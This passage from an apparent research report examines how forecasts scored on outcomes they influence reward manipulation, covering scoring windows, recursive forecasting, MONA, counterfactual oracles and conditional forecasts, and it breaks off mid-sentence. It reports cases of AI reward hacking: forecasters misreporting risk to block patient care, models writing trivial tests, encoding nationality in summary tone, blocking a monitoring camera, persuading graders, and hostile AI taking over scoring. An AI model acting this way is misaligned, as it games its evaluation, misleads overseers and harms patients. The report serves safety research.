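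This shows that the scores gave little reason to prefer one view of the long-run risks over another. It doesn't show that people who forecast the next few years well are bad at forecasting the rest of the century, because nobody knows the true long-run risks. In their short-range forecasts, participants expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technologies such as green hydrogen, so using the climate errors to correct the AI forecasts would have made those forecasts worse.

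### Fewer events to learn from

Shorter windows also contain fewer events. Of 100 untreated patients in the model, 90 die within 48 hours but only 17 or 18 within four, so the four-hour score contains less information about each patient's risk.

Suppose one forecaster knows the hourly risk, another puts it one fifth too low, and nobody acts on either forecast. If both forecast the same patients, the gap between their 48-hour scores would reach twice its standard error after about 420 patients. With four-hour scores, that would take about 2,200. The proportional increase is greater when deaths are rare. For patients with a 2% risk over 48 hours, the figures are about 20,000 and 240,000, so a window one twelfth as long requires about twelve times as many patients.

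A shorter scoring window makes dangerous errors harder to notice. If a flawed forecaster reported 9.5% for the original patient instead of 17.5%, staff would not give extra care, and 70 more patients out of every 100 would die within 48 hours. But the average four-hour penalty would rise by only 0.006, and that difference would not reach twice its standard error until about 370 patients had been scored. Counting deaths over two days would reveal the problem much sooner, so a hospital that used a short window for training would still need to monitor patients after the window ended.

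When the Forecasting Research Institute published its analysis of the 2022 tournament, only 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to unlikely events that didn't happen and to quantities that change slowly. So over short periods, a forecaster who knows little about a subject can score well by predicting that things will go on as before.

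Short windows produce scores sooner, and the unit can ask for a new forecast every four hours. Over two days, 12 forecasts would cover almost all the deaths that a single 48-hour forecast covers. But most high-risk patients would be receiving extra care after the first four hours, so the later scores would mainly measure how well the forecaster predicted deaths among treated patients.

### When people respond faster

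A window that excludes influence today may not exclude it next year. Suppose the unit comes to trust its forecaster and lets the reports trigger extra care automatically, so the care takes effect after one hour instead of four. If the care works as well as before, deaths within 48 hours fall from 20 to about 8 per 100 patients, so the hospital has a strong reason to make the change.

The four-hour risk is now 17.5% without extra care and 4.9% with it, so the forecast can again influence the outcome it is scored on, this time by about 13 percentage points. The forecaster scores better if this patient gets extra care, but the same is true for many other patients. If a second patient's four-hour risk is 5%, well below the trigger, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.048. Reporting just above 9.5% triggers care, which makes death much less likely and cuts the expected penalty to 0.021.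 The forecaster can improve its score by exaggerating the second patient's risk, which could leave less care for patients who need it more.

The designer could shorten the window to one hour. The original patient's one-hour risk is 4.7%, and the trigger becomes 2.5%. The score is again free of the forecasts' influence on outcomes, but each patient provides even less information, and staff have to extrapolate from one hour to 48. Speeding up the response made the forecasts more useful, but it also worsened these drawbacks of keeping their influence out of the score.

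The designer also has to allow for the fastest responses, not just the average one. Trading programs can react to a public market forecast within a fraction of a second, before most useful questions could resolve.

### Scoring forecasts before they resolve

A designer might try to ask about distant events without a long wait by scoring forecasts before their outcomes are known. Rubi and Johannes consider this for an oracle that cares only about a short step of time. If its reward depends on how good its unresolved forecasts look at the end of the step, it can gain by changing the outlook for the events it forecast. They argue that because this influence is immediate, the oracle has an opportunity for manipulation no matter how short the step is.

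The hospital model supports their argument. Suppose the unit asks for a 48-hour forecast but scores it after four hours against the doctors' latest estimate, which is 100% for patients who have already died. Extra care hasn't saved anyone yet, but the doctors know who is receiving it, so they put a surviving patient's risk over the remaining 44 hours at about 3% with extra care and 88% without it. A report of 70%, which prevents the extra care, has an average squared gap of 0.04 from their estimate, compared with 0.39 for a report just above 70%. The four-hour score therefore still rewards the forecaster for a report that prevents extra care, as the 48-hour score did.

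The alternative is to reward only forecasts that resolve within the step, which is hopefully too short for any manipulation to work. But Rubi and Johannes point out that the oracle would still have an incentive to affect both whether forecasts resolve in that time and how they resolve.

The wording of the question can distort the reports even if the forecaster has no influence on the outcome. Suppose the unit asks whether patients will die within 48 hours but scores only the forecasts that have resolved by hour four. Only a death can resolve the question that early, so the forecaster scores best by reporting a 100% chance of death for every patient, however healthy. The unit can avoid this by asking whether patients will die within four hours, because that question resolves for everyone by hour four.

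### Forecasters who prefer early results

A milder form of this distortion can arise when forecasters value early rewards more than later ones. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, explain it with a best-of-three series in which Alice has won the first match. She can win the series in the second or third match, while Bob can win it only in the third. A forecaster estimates the probability that Alice will win the series and receives a Brier score as soon as it ends.

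Let q be the true probability that Alice wins the series, e the probability that she wins it in the second match, and r the extra weight the forecaster gives to the earlier reward. The best report is

(q + e r) / (1 + e r).

If the players are evenly matched, q is 75% and e is 50%. A forecaster who values the earlier reward 20% more should report about 77%. If the question were whether Bob would win, the same forecaster should report about 23% instead of 25%, because the match can end early only if Bob loses. In both cases the forecaster misreports without affecting the matches.

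Hoga and Lehmann tested this idea with data from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events and earn reputation points once the outcomes are known. They classified its yes-or-no questions by hand. For 775 questions, such as who would control the US Senate after an election, the answer would be known at a scheduled time. Another 798 asked whether something would happen before a deadline, so the event could happen early but nobody could rule it out until the deadline. In their main analysis, they used about 215,000 forecasts by 202 people who had made many forecasts of both kinds. They compared each person's forecasts on the two types of question and weighted the forecasts to balance the topics.

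People systematically overstated the probability of events that could happen early. Under the fitted model, events that happened 70% of the time received an average forecast of about 79% if they could happen early and about 70% if they had a scheduled date. The slope relating forecasts to how often events happened was 1.07 for scheduled events and about 0.94 for events that could happen early. Systematic bias added 0.011 to the average Brier penalty for events that could happen early and 0.0023 for scheduled ones.

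The study was observational, so something other than impatience may explain at least part of the difference. People might forget to lower their forecasts as a deadline approaches and nothing happens, but this is less likely because the result was almost the same when Hoga and Lehmann used only each person's first forecast on each question. People might also overestimate the chance of dramatic events. As evidence against this, Hoga and Lehmann cite 197 other questions about events that could be ruled out early but couldn't happen early. Forecasts for these tended to be too low, as we would expect if forecasters were impatient, but the pattern was less clear, and most of the questions were about sports competitions.

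This result matters for the choice of window because closing a question early has a different effect from discounting rewards. Developers often train AI systems with *discounted* rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. Suppose a forecaster receives its score when a patient dies or reaches hour 48, and rewards lose 1% of their value each hour. If the patient has a constant hourly risk of death that amounts to 50% over 48 hours, and nobody acts on the forecast, the best report is about 57%. Discounting would reduce the weight the forecaster gives to the distant future, but it would also lead the forecaster to overstate the risk of death. A fixed closing time with equal weight for every outcome avoids this distortion.

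Hoga and Lehmann also favour asking about fixed dates and waiting until then to give the reward, though they note some drawbacks. Someone has to choose the date, and a forecast for a single date gives less information than a forecast of when the event will happen. Asking about many dates recovers some of that information but requires more scoring. The method also doesn't delay informal rewards, since a commentator who correctly predicts a war can gain a reputation as soon as it starts.

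Evaluators can also bias their results by looking only at events that happened soon after people forecast them. Most of those events will have happened earlier than expected, so even perfectly calibrated forecasts will look too low. Hoga and Lehmann therefore excluded 35 questions whose outcomes might not have been known when they collected the data. A hospital testing a shorter window on old records would likewise have to include every patient, not just those who died early.

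### What people can still ask

If an oracle earns rewards only for forecasts that resolve within a short step, people can use it only for questions that resolve that quickly. Rubi and Johannes suggest people might link short forecasts together to reach further ahead. They think short steps may help prevent AI systems from deceiving their developers for later gain, but they are not optimistic that short steps can make predictions safe.

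Their pessimism is well founded for a general-purpose oracle. Its users would ask about many subjects, respond at different speeds and often want to know about dangers that had not yet produced any signs. But the example of the patient with a constant risk shows that a shorter window doesn't always make predictions less useful. A hospital that had measured its response times, and had good evidence that early deaths indicated later risk, could use a short window with little loss to its patients.

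Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for a different danger. They consider asking a language model to predict future research, perhaps including solutions to AI safety problems. If users ask about the distant future, the most likely author of an impressive paper may be a malicious AI system. A model that accurately predicted that system's writing could give users text designed to manipulate them. Asking only about the near future makes this less likely, but it also leaves the imagined researchers less time to make progress.

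Asking for too much progress in a short window can bring the danger back. If users ask for a complete solution that humans would be very unlikely to find within a year, the model may assign a higher probability to an AI author than to a human one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest dividing the research into parts and asking for many separate near-term predictions. This recovers some of the lost work, though not the parts that depend on earlier results. The risk can also accumulate across predictions. If each has an independent 1% chance of imitating a malicious system, users should expect about one such imitation in every 100 predictions.

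Asking near-term questions about research would also rarely prevent readers from influencing the score. The scoring window would have to be shorter than the time readers take to respond, and a few hours of research seldom reveal what several years would produce.

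## Reaching longer horizons while scoring only the near term

People often need forecasts about events months away, but a system that optimises only for rewards it can earn soon has little incentive to get those right. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical model called Requiem with this problem. Its forecasts for the coming month are excellent because its developers scored such forecasts against real events. They scored longer-range forecasts using another model's immediate judgement, which rewarded reasoning that looked good. When someone asks Requiem in August about a presidential election in November, it gives a polished but unreliable answer.

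Arun proposes replacing the three-month forecast with a chain of one-month forecasts, each predicting the next one. He argues for the idea in the post but doesn't test it in an experiment.

### The election, month by month

On 7 August, the developers ask the model to predict what it will say on 7 September when asked to predict its 7 October election forecast. On 7 September, they ask it to predict its 7 October forecast, and score the August prediction by how close it came to the September one. On 7 October, they ask who will win, and use the answer to score the September prediction. On 7 November, they score the October forecast against the result.

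Only the last score uses the election result, so the argument for honesty starts there and works backwards. The October forecaster does best by reporting the true probability, provided the report doesn't affect the election. Suppose the September forecaster thinks October's polls are equally likely to be good for a candidate, making a win 80% likely, or bad, making it 30% likely. If the penalty is the squared gap between the September and October forecasts, the best September report is the average, 55%, which is also the candidate's chance of winning as of September. The same reasoning shows that the August forecaster also does best by reporting honestly.

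The model might foresee that its October self will make a mistake, and copy the mistake in advance. Arun replies that the October self has a reason to avoid any mistake it can identify, so forecasting the result remains the best strategy. The developers would explain this argument to the model along with the scoring.

### Temporal difference learning

The chain resembles *temporal difference learning*, a long-established family of reinforcement learning methods that correct an earlier estimate using a later one. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, explains, the alternative known as Monte Carlo learning needs a whole episode before it can compute its target, while temporal difference learning can compute one at every step. Its update rule is

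V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ].

V(s) is the estimate in the current situation s, V(s′) is the estimate in the next one, and r is any reward received in between. The discount γ sets how much later rewards count, and η sets the size of each correction. In the election example, r is 0 until the result arrives and γ is 1, so the correction depends only on the difference between successive forecasts. If the August forecast was 60%, the September forecast is 50% and η is 0.1, training moves the model's August estimate to 59%.

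Temporal difference learning teaches a system to predict, whereas Arun's recursive forecasting is meant to give an already capable system a reason to use its ability, perhaps even before any training on the chain. The temporal difference update rule treats the next forecast as a fixed target, so it doesn't reward the current forecast for moving that target closer. But Arun's proposal is for models that seek reward, and such a model might choose its current forecast partly for its effect on the next one.

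### What the proposal requires

The final result must be reliable. If the model predicts that hostile AI systems will control the scoring by November, its highest-scoring October forecast is whatever those systems would reward, and the earlier forecasts will follow. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any such takeover. A measurement can also fail to capture what people want to know. A model asked which auditing technique will best catch misaligned AI might recommend one that does well on the developers' test models but fails on real cases.

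The model also has to believe that the developers will do the scoring they describe. If it suspects it is only being evaluated, it may go back to giving answers that look good immediately. Arun also warns against using the forecasts as a training target for another AI system, since that system could learn to tamper with the measurement that determines the final score.

Finally, the forecast must not substantially affect the result. Arun illustrates the danger with several AI companies that ask a recursive forecaster whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The forecaster predicts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, decides that being cautious alone would achieve nothing, and speeds up too. When the forecast is finally scored, it is counted as correct.

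This last condition permits forecasts of a hurricane's path, which help people prepare, but excludes most forecasts that people use to prevent something. *Future-as-Label* (2026), a paper on training language models with delayed results, starts from a similar restriction, describing the outcomes it uses as independent of the model.

### When one forecast moves the next

Even if a forecast can't affect the election, it can affect the next forecast. Voters may take weeks to change their minds, but a model can read its own earlier answer in a fraction of a second, and commentators and betting markets may repeat that answer within a day. Scoring a forecast against the next forecast instead of the election result therefore uses a target that the forecast can influence much sooner.

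Take a chain with two forecasts. Let p₁ be the first, and let q be the probability that the evidence supports when the second is due, including anything worth learning from the first. Suppose the second forecaster nevertheless gives the first an additional weight w:

p₂ = w p₁ + (1 − w) q.

The first forecaster's penalty is then

(p₁ − p₂)² = (1 − w)² (p₁ − q)².

The table shows what happens if the first forecast is 70% and the evidence supports 30%.

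| Weight on the first forecast | Second forecast | Penalty for the first | Error of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.16 | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.04 | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 62% | 0.0064 | 32 points |
| 1 | 70% | 0 | 40 points |

At a weight of 0.8, the first forecaster's penalty is close to zero, although its forecast was 40 points off and the second forecast, which people will rely on just before the event, is off by 32. An honest first report of 30% would still do slightly better, with no penalty. The weight therefore makes accuracy matter less, but doesn't by itself reward a wrong answer. At a weight of 1, every answer gets the same perfect score.

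A forecaster that could raise the weight its successor gives its forecast would have a stronger incentive to do that. Suppose it can focus on either the number or the argument. A careful number with a plain argument has an average squared gap of 0.04 from the later evidence and receives a weight of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.01. A careless number with a compelling argument has a gap of 0.09 but receives a weight of 0.9, for a penalty of 0.0009. The careless number makes the second forecast's squared error about seven times as large, yet the first forecaster's penalty is less than a tenth as large. Requiem's polished reasoning would benefit it again, this time by persuading its successor.

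It is uncertain how much weight language models would give to earlier forecasts. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested six small open models on 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a later news item. The models often moved their forecasts in the same direction as human forecasters on Metaculus, but by much too little. This is consistent with giving earlier forecasts a high weight, but the models didn't see their own previous forecasts, and much larger models may respond better to news.

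Developers could look for the problem in their own chains using a measure described in *Martingale Score* (2025). It measures how well a model's earlier belief alone predicts its later changes of belief. If a forecaster uses evidence well, its earlier belief should not predict these changes. But the test would miss a chain in which every forecast copied the last, because there would be no changes to predict.

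Developers could also keep earlier answers out of the later model's instructions, which would remove the fastest way for those answers to influence it. Published forecasts would still reach the later model through news reports and betting odds. Even without any influence, a model that made the same mistake each month would give matching answers.

### What the last score corrects

If the first forecast can't move the event, the last score works against excessive weight. The second forecaster's expected penalty is

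w² (p₁ − q)² + q (1 − q),

which is lowest when w is zero. At a weight of 0.8 in the example, copying costs the second forecaster an extra 0.10. If it responds by relying on the evidence, the first forecaster will face the full penalty of 0.16 for saying 70%. In a longer chain the correction has to travel back one link at a time.

It also needs real results. With a weight of 0.8, the second forecaster's extra penalty would reach twice its standard error after about 33 resolved questions of this kind. With a weight of 0.2, the second forecast would be off by only 8 points, so reaching that threshold would take about 525 questions. Elections are too rare to supply that many, so the developers would have to rely on what the model learned from other questions.

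Small biases can add up from one forecast to the next. Suppose the model adds 3 percentage points of optimism to each forecast and predicts that its later forecasts will include the same bias. The October forecast is then 3 points too high, the September one 6 and the August one 9, but each is only 3 points from its own target. Arun calculates that a steady bias of this kind accumulates in proportion to the number of steps under the Brier score, and exponentially under the logarithmic score. Training should reduce it, since there is an error at every step, but the August score reflects only a third of the August forecast's bias.

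The last score gives much less protection if an early forecast moves the event. Suppose the newspaper from the bank example publishes a forecast, readers react, and a second forecaster then reports the chance of a run. If the first forecast is 90%, the true chance becomes 90%, the second forecaster honestly reports 90%, and the first forecast receives a perfect score. A first forecast of 10% would also have received a perfect score. Over many such cases, the outcomes would match the second forecasts, and the scores would not show that the newspaper had caused most of the runs.

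The chain partly fixes one problem with direct Brier scoring, which rewards the newspaper for printing 100% because near-certain events are easier to predict. The chain's first link compares two probabilities, so if no news arrives in between, this reward disappears and only the three self-consistent forecasts score perfectly. If news does arrive, the forecaster can again gain by making the next forecast more predictable. In the earlier intensive care unit example, scoring a 48-hour forecast after four hours against the doctors' latest estimate amounts to one link of a chain, and the report that prevented extra care still scored best.

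An incentive that distorts the last forecast in a chain can also distort the earlier ones. In the earlier gradual-reaction example, the self-consistent forecast is 30%, and each percentage-point change in the report moves the event's probability by a fifth of a point. The best-scoring report is then 23.3%. If only the October forecast has this influence, the August and September forecasters score best by predicting the October report. The public would then read 23.3% for three months, although the event's eventual probability would be 28.7%.

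### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

The second proposal drops the real outcome from the score altogether, or at least the part of it that lies in the future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method from Google DeepMind whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the system learns to choose the action with the highest value of

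immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead credits the action with the rewards that follow over the rest of the episode. Under MONA, a system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is worth taking.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want and may not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA system chooses an action, it has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval for that action, for example by misleading a human rater.

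They tested MONA in three small settings, using the same rewards for both training methods:

- A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on a separate set of good ones. The MONA model earned less reward on its own tests and did better on the separate set.
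- The same model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided each case from its summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A model ignoring nationality could average at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ordinarily trained model exceeded this by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, while the MONA model scored about 0.4.
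- In Camera Dropbox, a simple game on a 4 × 4 grid, an agent should push one box into a hole. It can earn more by first blocking a camera with a box and then pushing in two. Agents that planned far enough ahead did so, and the MONA agent did not.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network version of the game, using data the original team released. The ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the original overseers, which had perfect foresight, with simple classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. The best run still had no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each configuration once. An agent that fails this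 often has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe.

### A forecast graded on reading

None of these experiments involved forecasting an event that readers could then change. Farquhar and colleagues modelled a system that influences its own evaluation, one that hides its reasoning from a monitor and one that tampers with its reward, but not one that makes self-fulfilling forecasts. They also state that MONA can't prevent reward hacking that takes a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. The 70% report in the intensive care unit takes a single step, so if the immediate reward were the forecast's Brier score after 48 hours, MONA would not change the incentive to give that report.

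The approval half could remove it. Suppose an overseer reads each report and its reasoning and grades them within minutes. Extra care takes four hours to work, so the patient's survival can't affect the grade. The output now affects the score only through the overseer's judgement. Unlike a four-hour scoring window, this arrangement can also handle the patient who is in no danger for the first 20 hours, because the overseer can immediately approve a warning about tomorrow night.

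Much then depends on what the overseer judges. An overseer who judges how accurate the report will turn out to be, and who knows the staff's rule, will give the best grade to 70%, just as the Brier score did. MONA had removed the incentive that came from scoring the outcome, but it would return through the overseer's prediction of that outcome. Judging whether the report gives a sound estimate of the risk the patient would face without extra care avoids this. So does judging whether the report will help the patient, though the overseer then needs to know what a good result is, which is easier in a hospital than in politics.

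The overseer's knowledge also limits the forecaster. If the overseer reads the same chart and thinks the risk is 40%, a forecaster that knows it is 90% has to persuade the overseer or lose reward. It could explain its reasoning, but Farquhar and colleagues note that letting a system argue for its action before the overseer grades it can make single-step hacking more likely. They accept that their method loses some performance. They say a MONA system would have had difficulty learning the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. The forecasts that would add most to an overseer's knowledge are likely to be surprising in the same way.

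Farquhar and colleagues found that using real results to improve the overseer can undo the benefit. In the loan setting, they based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The system soon learned to pass nationality to that copy through the summary's tone. They suggest an overseer could consult a prediction market, but warn that traders might spot a hidden trick and bet on its success without telling anyone it was a trick.

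Hospital records could mislead an overseer in a less obvious way. Extra care saves most of the patients given a 90% risk forecast, so those forecasts score poorly. An overseer who learned from past scores would start to approve 70% forecasts instead, even if no forecaster had ever tried to influence an outcome.

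## Ways to keep the forecast useful and its influence out of the score

A designer can keep the scoring window as long as the question needs and instead change which forecasts count, where the grading happens, what the forecaster learns from, or what the question asks. In the intensive care example, the score should still depend on whether the patient survives 48 hours, but it should no longer reward the forecaster for keeping the patient from extra care by reporting 70%.

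### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a design in which the forecaster writes its answer, and a random draw then decides whether anyone will read it. Usually, the designers immediately shut the forecaster down with a reward of zero and then read the answer. Occasionally, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and gives the reward. They call this design a counterfactual oracle, and this report calls it *hidden-forecast scoring*.

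Let H be the event that the draw hides the forecast. The forecaster earns nothing unless H happens, so it does best by preparing for that case. A report that nobody reads can't change the outcome, so under any proper scoring rule the best report is

P(event | H),

the probability of the event if the forecast goes unread.

If staff don't read the forecast for the patient in the intensive care unit, they give no extra care and the risk of death stays at 90%. The forecaster has to answer before the draw that decides whether staff will read the forecast, so it reports 90% every time. When staff do read it, they give extra care and the risk falls to 20%. The forecast is then far from the actual risk, but staff need the 90% figure because they want to know who would be in danger without extra care.

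The report's meaning therefore depends on what people do when they can't see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that someone who asks whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if doctors try the treatment when the draw hides the forecast. Suppose the unit decided, as a precaution, to give extra care to every patient whose forecast was hidden. The best report would then be 20%. Staff who read it would assume the patient was low-risk and withhold extra care, and 90 out of 100 such patients would die.

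The design can also fail to give people the number they need. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company earned a fixed amount. If the public saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the network's prediction. The network learned to predict the unread case perfectly but stayed wrong about the public one. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, it predicted 6 and the company earned 7.8. A published forecast would have been correct only if it had been 10.5. An investor who wants to know next year's actual profit therefore gets the wrong figure. Armstrong concedes in *Contest* (2019), a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask such an oracle, that the answer describes a different world from the one its readers are in.

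Hidden-forecast scoring removes the reward for influencing the outcome, but the published forecast can still influence it. Suppose the bank from the earlier example would have an 80% chance of a run if the newspaper printed nothing. The newspaper's AI would print 80%, which would raise the chance to 82.1%. Although the AI would no longer have a reason to print 100%, printing 10% would have saved the bank.

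### What hiding costs

If the unit hides 1% of its forecasts for 10,000 of these patients, 100 patients go without extra care. About 90 of them die instead of 20, which makes 70 extra deaths. On average, hiding 1% of the forecasts keeps 99% of their usefulness, but a hospital would have trouble defending those deaths to the families.

Hiding a smaller share of forecasts slows the learning without reducing the deaths it causes. As calculated earlier, it takes about 420 untreated patients to tell an accurate forecaster from one that puts the hourly risk a fifth too low. Hiding 420 forecasts leads to about 290 additional deaths whether the unit hides one in ten or one in a hundred, but at one in a hundred it needs 42,000 patients to hide that many.

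A hospital can avoid much of this by running the forecaster silently before anyone relies on it, as the researchers in the Saudi trial did on each ward. Those patients would have had no forecast anyway, so the only drawback of the silent period is the delay. Treatments and patients change, though, so the unit would eventually need new cases in which nobody had acted on the forecast.

### Leaks from other forecasts

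When staff can't see a forecast, the natural thing to do is ask again. Suppose the unit has a second forecaster, which also has 1% of its reports hidden, and staff consult it whenever they can't see the report of the main one. The second forecaster reports 90%, staff usually read it, and the patient gets extra care. The main forecaster's hidden cases now end in death only

0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 90% = 20.7%

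of the time, so its best report is about 21%. Staff read that report for 99 patients out of 100 and withhold extra care from all of them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking another oracle the same question after an answer has been hidden. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, the post that announced the design, a reader asked why the oracle couldn't assume that all its future answers would also go unread. Armstrong replied that with n questions and a chance ε of hiding each answer, the oracle would be describing a world with probability εⁿ. For three questions and a 1% chance, that is one in a million. The person asking would also be very frustrated in that world and would probably behave oddly. Armstrong would rather hide fewer answers than allow repeated questions.

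A rule against asking again binds only people who accept it. If two investment firms each run such a forecaster for the same market and hide answers at different times, each firm's published forecasts still affect the outcomes in the other's hidden cases. To prevent this, the firms would have to hide their answers at the same times.

Commenters on *Contest* found a related leak over time. One proposed asking an oracle to predict the most useful message its users would write to themselves a week later if its answer stayed hidden. If the users consulted a second oracle during that week, the second oracle's answer could carry a message from a week further on, and so on. A hostile AI that came to power in one of those futures could write the message. The same commenter later suggested that people stop using oracles for N days whenever an oracle with an N-day window has an answer hidden. For a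 daily question with a seven-day window and a 1% chance of hiding, people would go without a forecast on about 7% of days instead of 1%.

### Grading in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) isolate the grader instead of the answer. Their system runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero, so the reward for an answer is final before the answer can affect the outside world.

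The door ensures that nobody outside can react before scoring ends, however fast they are, which a short scoring window alone can't guarantee. But the operator can't see what happens outside either. The operator can grade a proof, a computer program or an argument for a research plan, and could grade a forecast of something already over by bringing the result into the room in a sealed envelope, but can't check from inside the room whether a patient upstairs will survive the next 48 hours. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their system has an incentive to be convincing, and that the reward favours correct answers only as far as the operator can recognise them. They consider this failure tolerable because it isn't dangerous in the way a grab for power would be. After discovering a faulty answer, a better-informed team can go back in and ask for the best argument against the next proposal.

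Even with the room sealed, the system might learn a wrong model of where its reward comes from. The computer stores each reward in memory, and a clever system might evaluate whether it could trick the operator into starting something that later alters that memory. Cohen and colleagues penalize models of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode. They assume that a model needs more memory if outside events affect the reward in it. Given that assumption, they prove that with a severe enough penalty the system will probably eventually have no incentive to affect the outside world. They also prove that its rewards will eventually be at least as good as a human mentor's.

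Both results hold only in the limit, so they guarantee nothing about any particular early answer. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run, because it must consider an enormous range of possible worlds. It is meant as a precise design to reason about, in the hope that its safety features will carry over to practical systems.

### Training on events that are already over

Developers can already do something close to the sealed envelope. They ask a model to forecast events whose outcomes the developers already know, and score it immediately. A forecast can't change a finished election, so training doesn't reward influence, even if the window in the question was a year long. FutureWorld, the training system described earlier, lacks this protection because its events are still undecided.

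In practice, the method can safely use only events that happened after the language model's training text ends. The text may report the outcomes of earlier events, in which case the model recalls them instead of forecasting. If the text ends in January and developers train the forecaster in July, they can safely use only events from those six months. They also have to keep later news out of anything the model looks up.

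The forecast then means the probability of the event under the conditions in the records, including whatever people did at the time. The age of the records therefore matters. Suppose a hospital unit trains its forecaster on patients from before it had any forecasts. The forecaster predicts a 90% risk of death, staff give extra care, and 20% die. The next year the unit retrains it on only the new records. The forecaster now predicts a 20% risk, staff withhold extra care, and 90% die. If this continues, the results alternate and an average of 55% die, although each year's forecast matches the records the forecaster was trained on.

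Keeping the old records prevents this, but we still don't know how the forecaster will behave once people read its reports. Hubinger and colleagues hope for a predictor that makes each output the best prediction it can. But they point out that knowing only that a model was trained to predict isn't enough to know what it will do in unfamiliar situations. They are also unsure whether a model trained on past data will generalise to the future.

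Having readers who react to its forecasts is one such unfamiliar situation for a model. Nobody reacts to forecasts about past patients, so a forecaster that ignores the effects of its reports gives the same answers as one that would exploit them, and training can't select between them. In the working unit, one reports 90% and the other 70%. Developers could add practice cases with simulated readers to tell the two apart, but a capable model might learn to recognise the simulations.

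### Asking about each action separately

The unit could instead ask for two *conditional forecasts*, the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it. Neither depends on what staff decide, so honest forecasts of 20% and 90% stay correct however staff react. The pair is also more useful than a hidden forecast of 90% because it shows how much extra care would help. The hidden forecast would be the same for a patient whom no treatment could save.

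The difficulty is now in scoring the forecasts, because staff can take only one action for each patient and the outcome tests only one of the two forecasts. Hudson illustrates the problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A decision-maker wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. The forecaster earns the logarithmic score for the action taken.

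| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56 |

The forecaster scores better by understating how good A, the better action, is, because the outcome of B is easier to predict. The decision maker then never takes A, so nobody discovers the lie. Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem extends beyond the logarithmic score. With a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest forecasts to a decision maker who always takes the action that looks best.

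In the intensive care unit, honest forecasts of the risk with and without extra care lead staff to give the care, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, staff see no point in the care and withhold it. The score then depends only on its honest forecast of a 90% risk without the care, and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. That is lower than the 0.13 it could get by reporting a single risk of 70%, and patients are just as likely to die as they would be under that report.

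Decision-makers can restore honesty by sometimes acting at random. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011, as Hudson recounts, that this works if every action has some chance of being taken. Suppose the unit gives extra care with probability 0.99 and withholds it with probability 0.01, and divides each penalty by the probability of the action it followed. The expected total is

0.99 × (penalty with care / 0.99) + 0.01 × (penalty without care / 0.01),

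which is the sum of the two penalties. The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by shifting them. The price is familiar, since withholding care from 1% of 10,000 patients again means about 70 extra deaths. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) makes the same complaint, that users must sometimes choose an action they expect to be worse. Rare actions also carry very large weights, so learning from them takes a great deal of data.

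Hidden-forecast scoring can supply the randomness. *Contest* suggests that people who want to fund the best research team should commit to funding two random teams whenever the oracle's answer is hidden, and compare them a year later. The unit could likewise toss a coin to decide whether each patient with a hidden forecast gets extra care, in effect running a permanent randomised trial on 1% of its patients. The forecaster would then do best by reporting both risks honestly. Half of the 100 patients with hidden forecasts would get extra care, cutting the extra deaths from 70 to 35, but the unit would collect only half as many untreated cases.

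*Proxy Forecasting* proposes avoiding random choice by scoring forecasts of something people will observe whichever action they take. The four-hour death rate discussed earlier is such a proxy, because extra care can't change it. Like other proxies, it helps only if it indicates what the actions will lead to.

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson keeps the conditional questions and the full window but asks two forecasters. Each one's score is its own accuracy score minus its rival's, so whatever one gains the other loses. Suppose they report p and r for the action that staff take, and the event's true probability under that action is q. With the Brier score, the forecaster that reported p expects to gain

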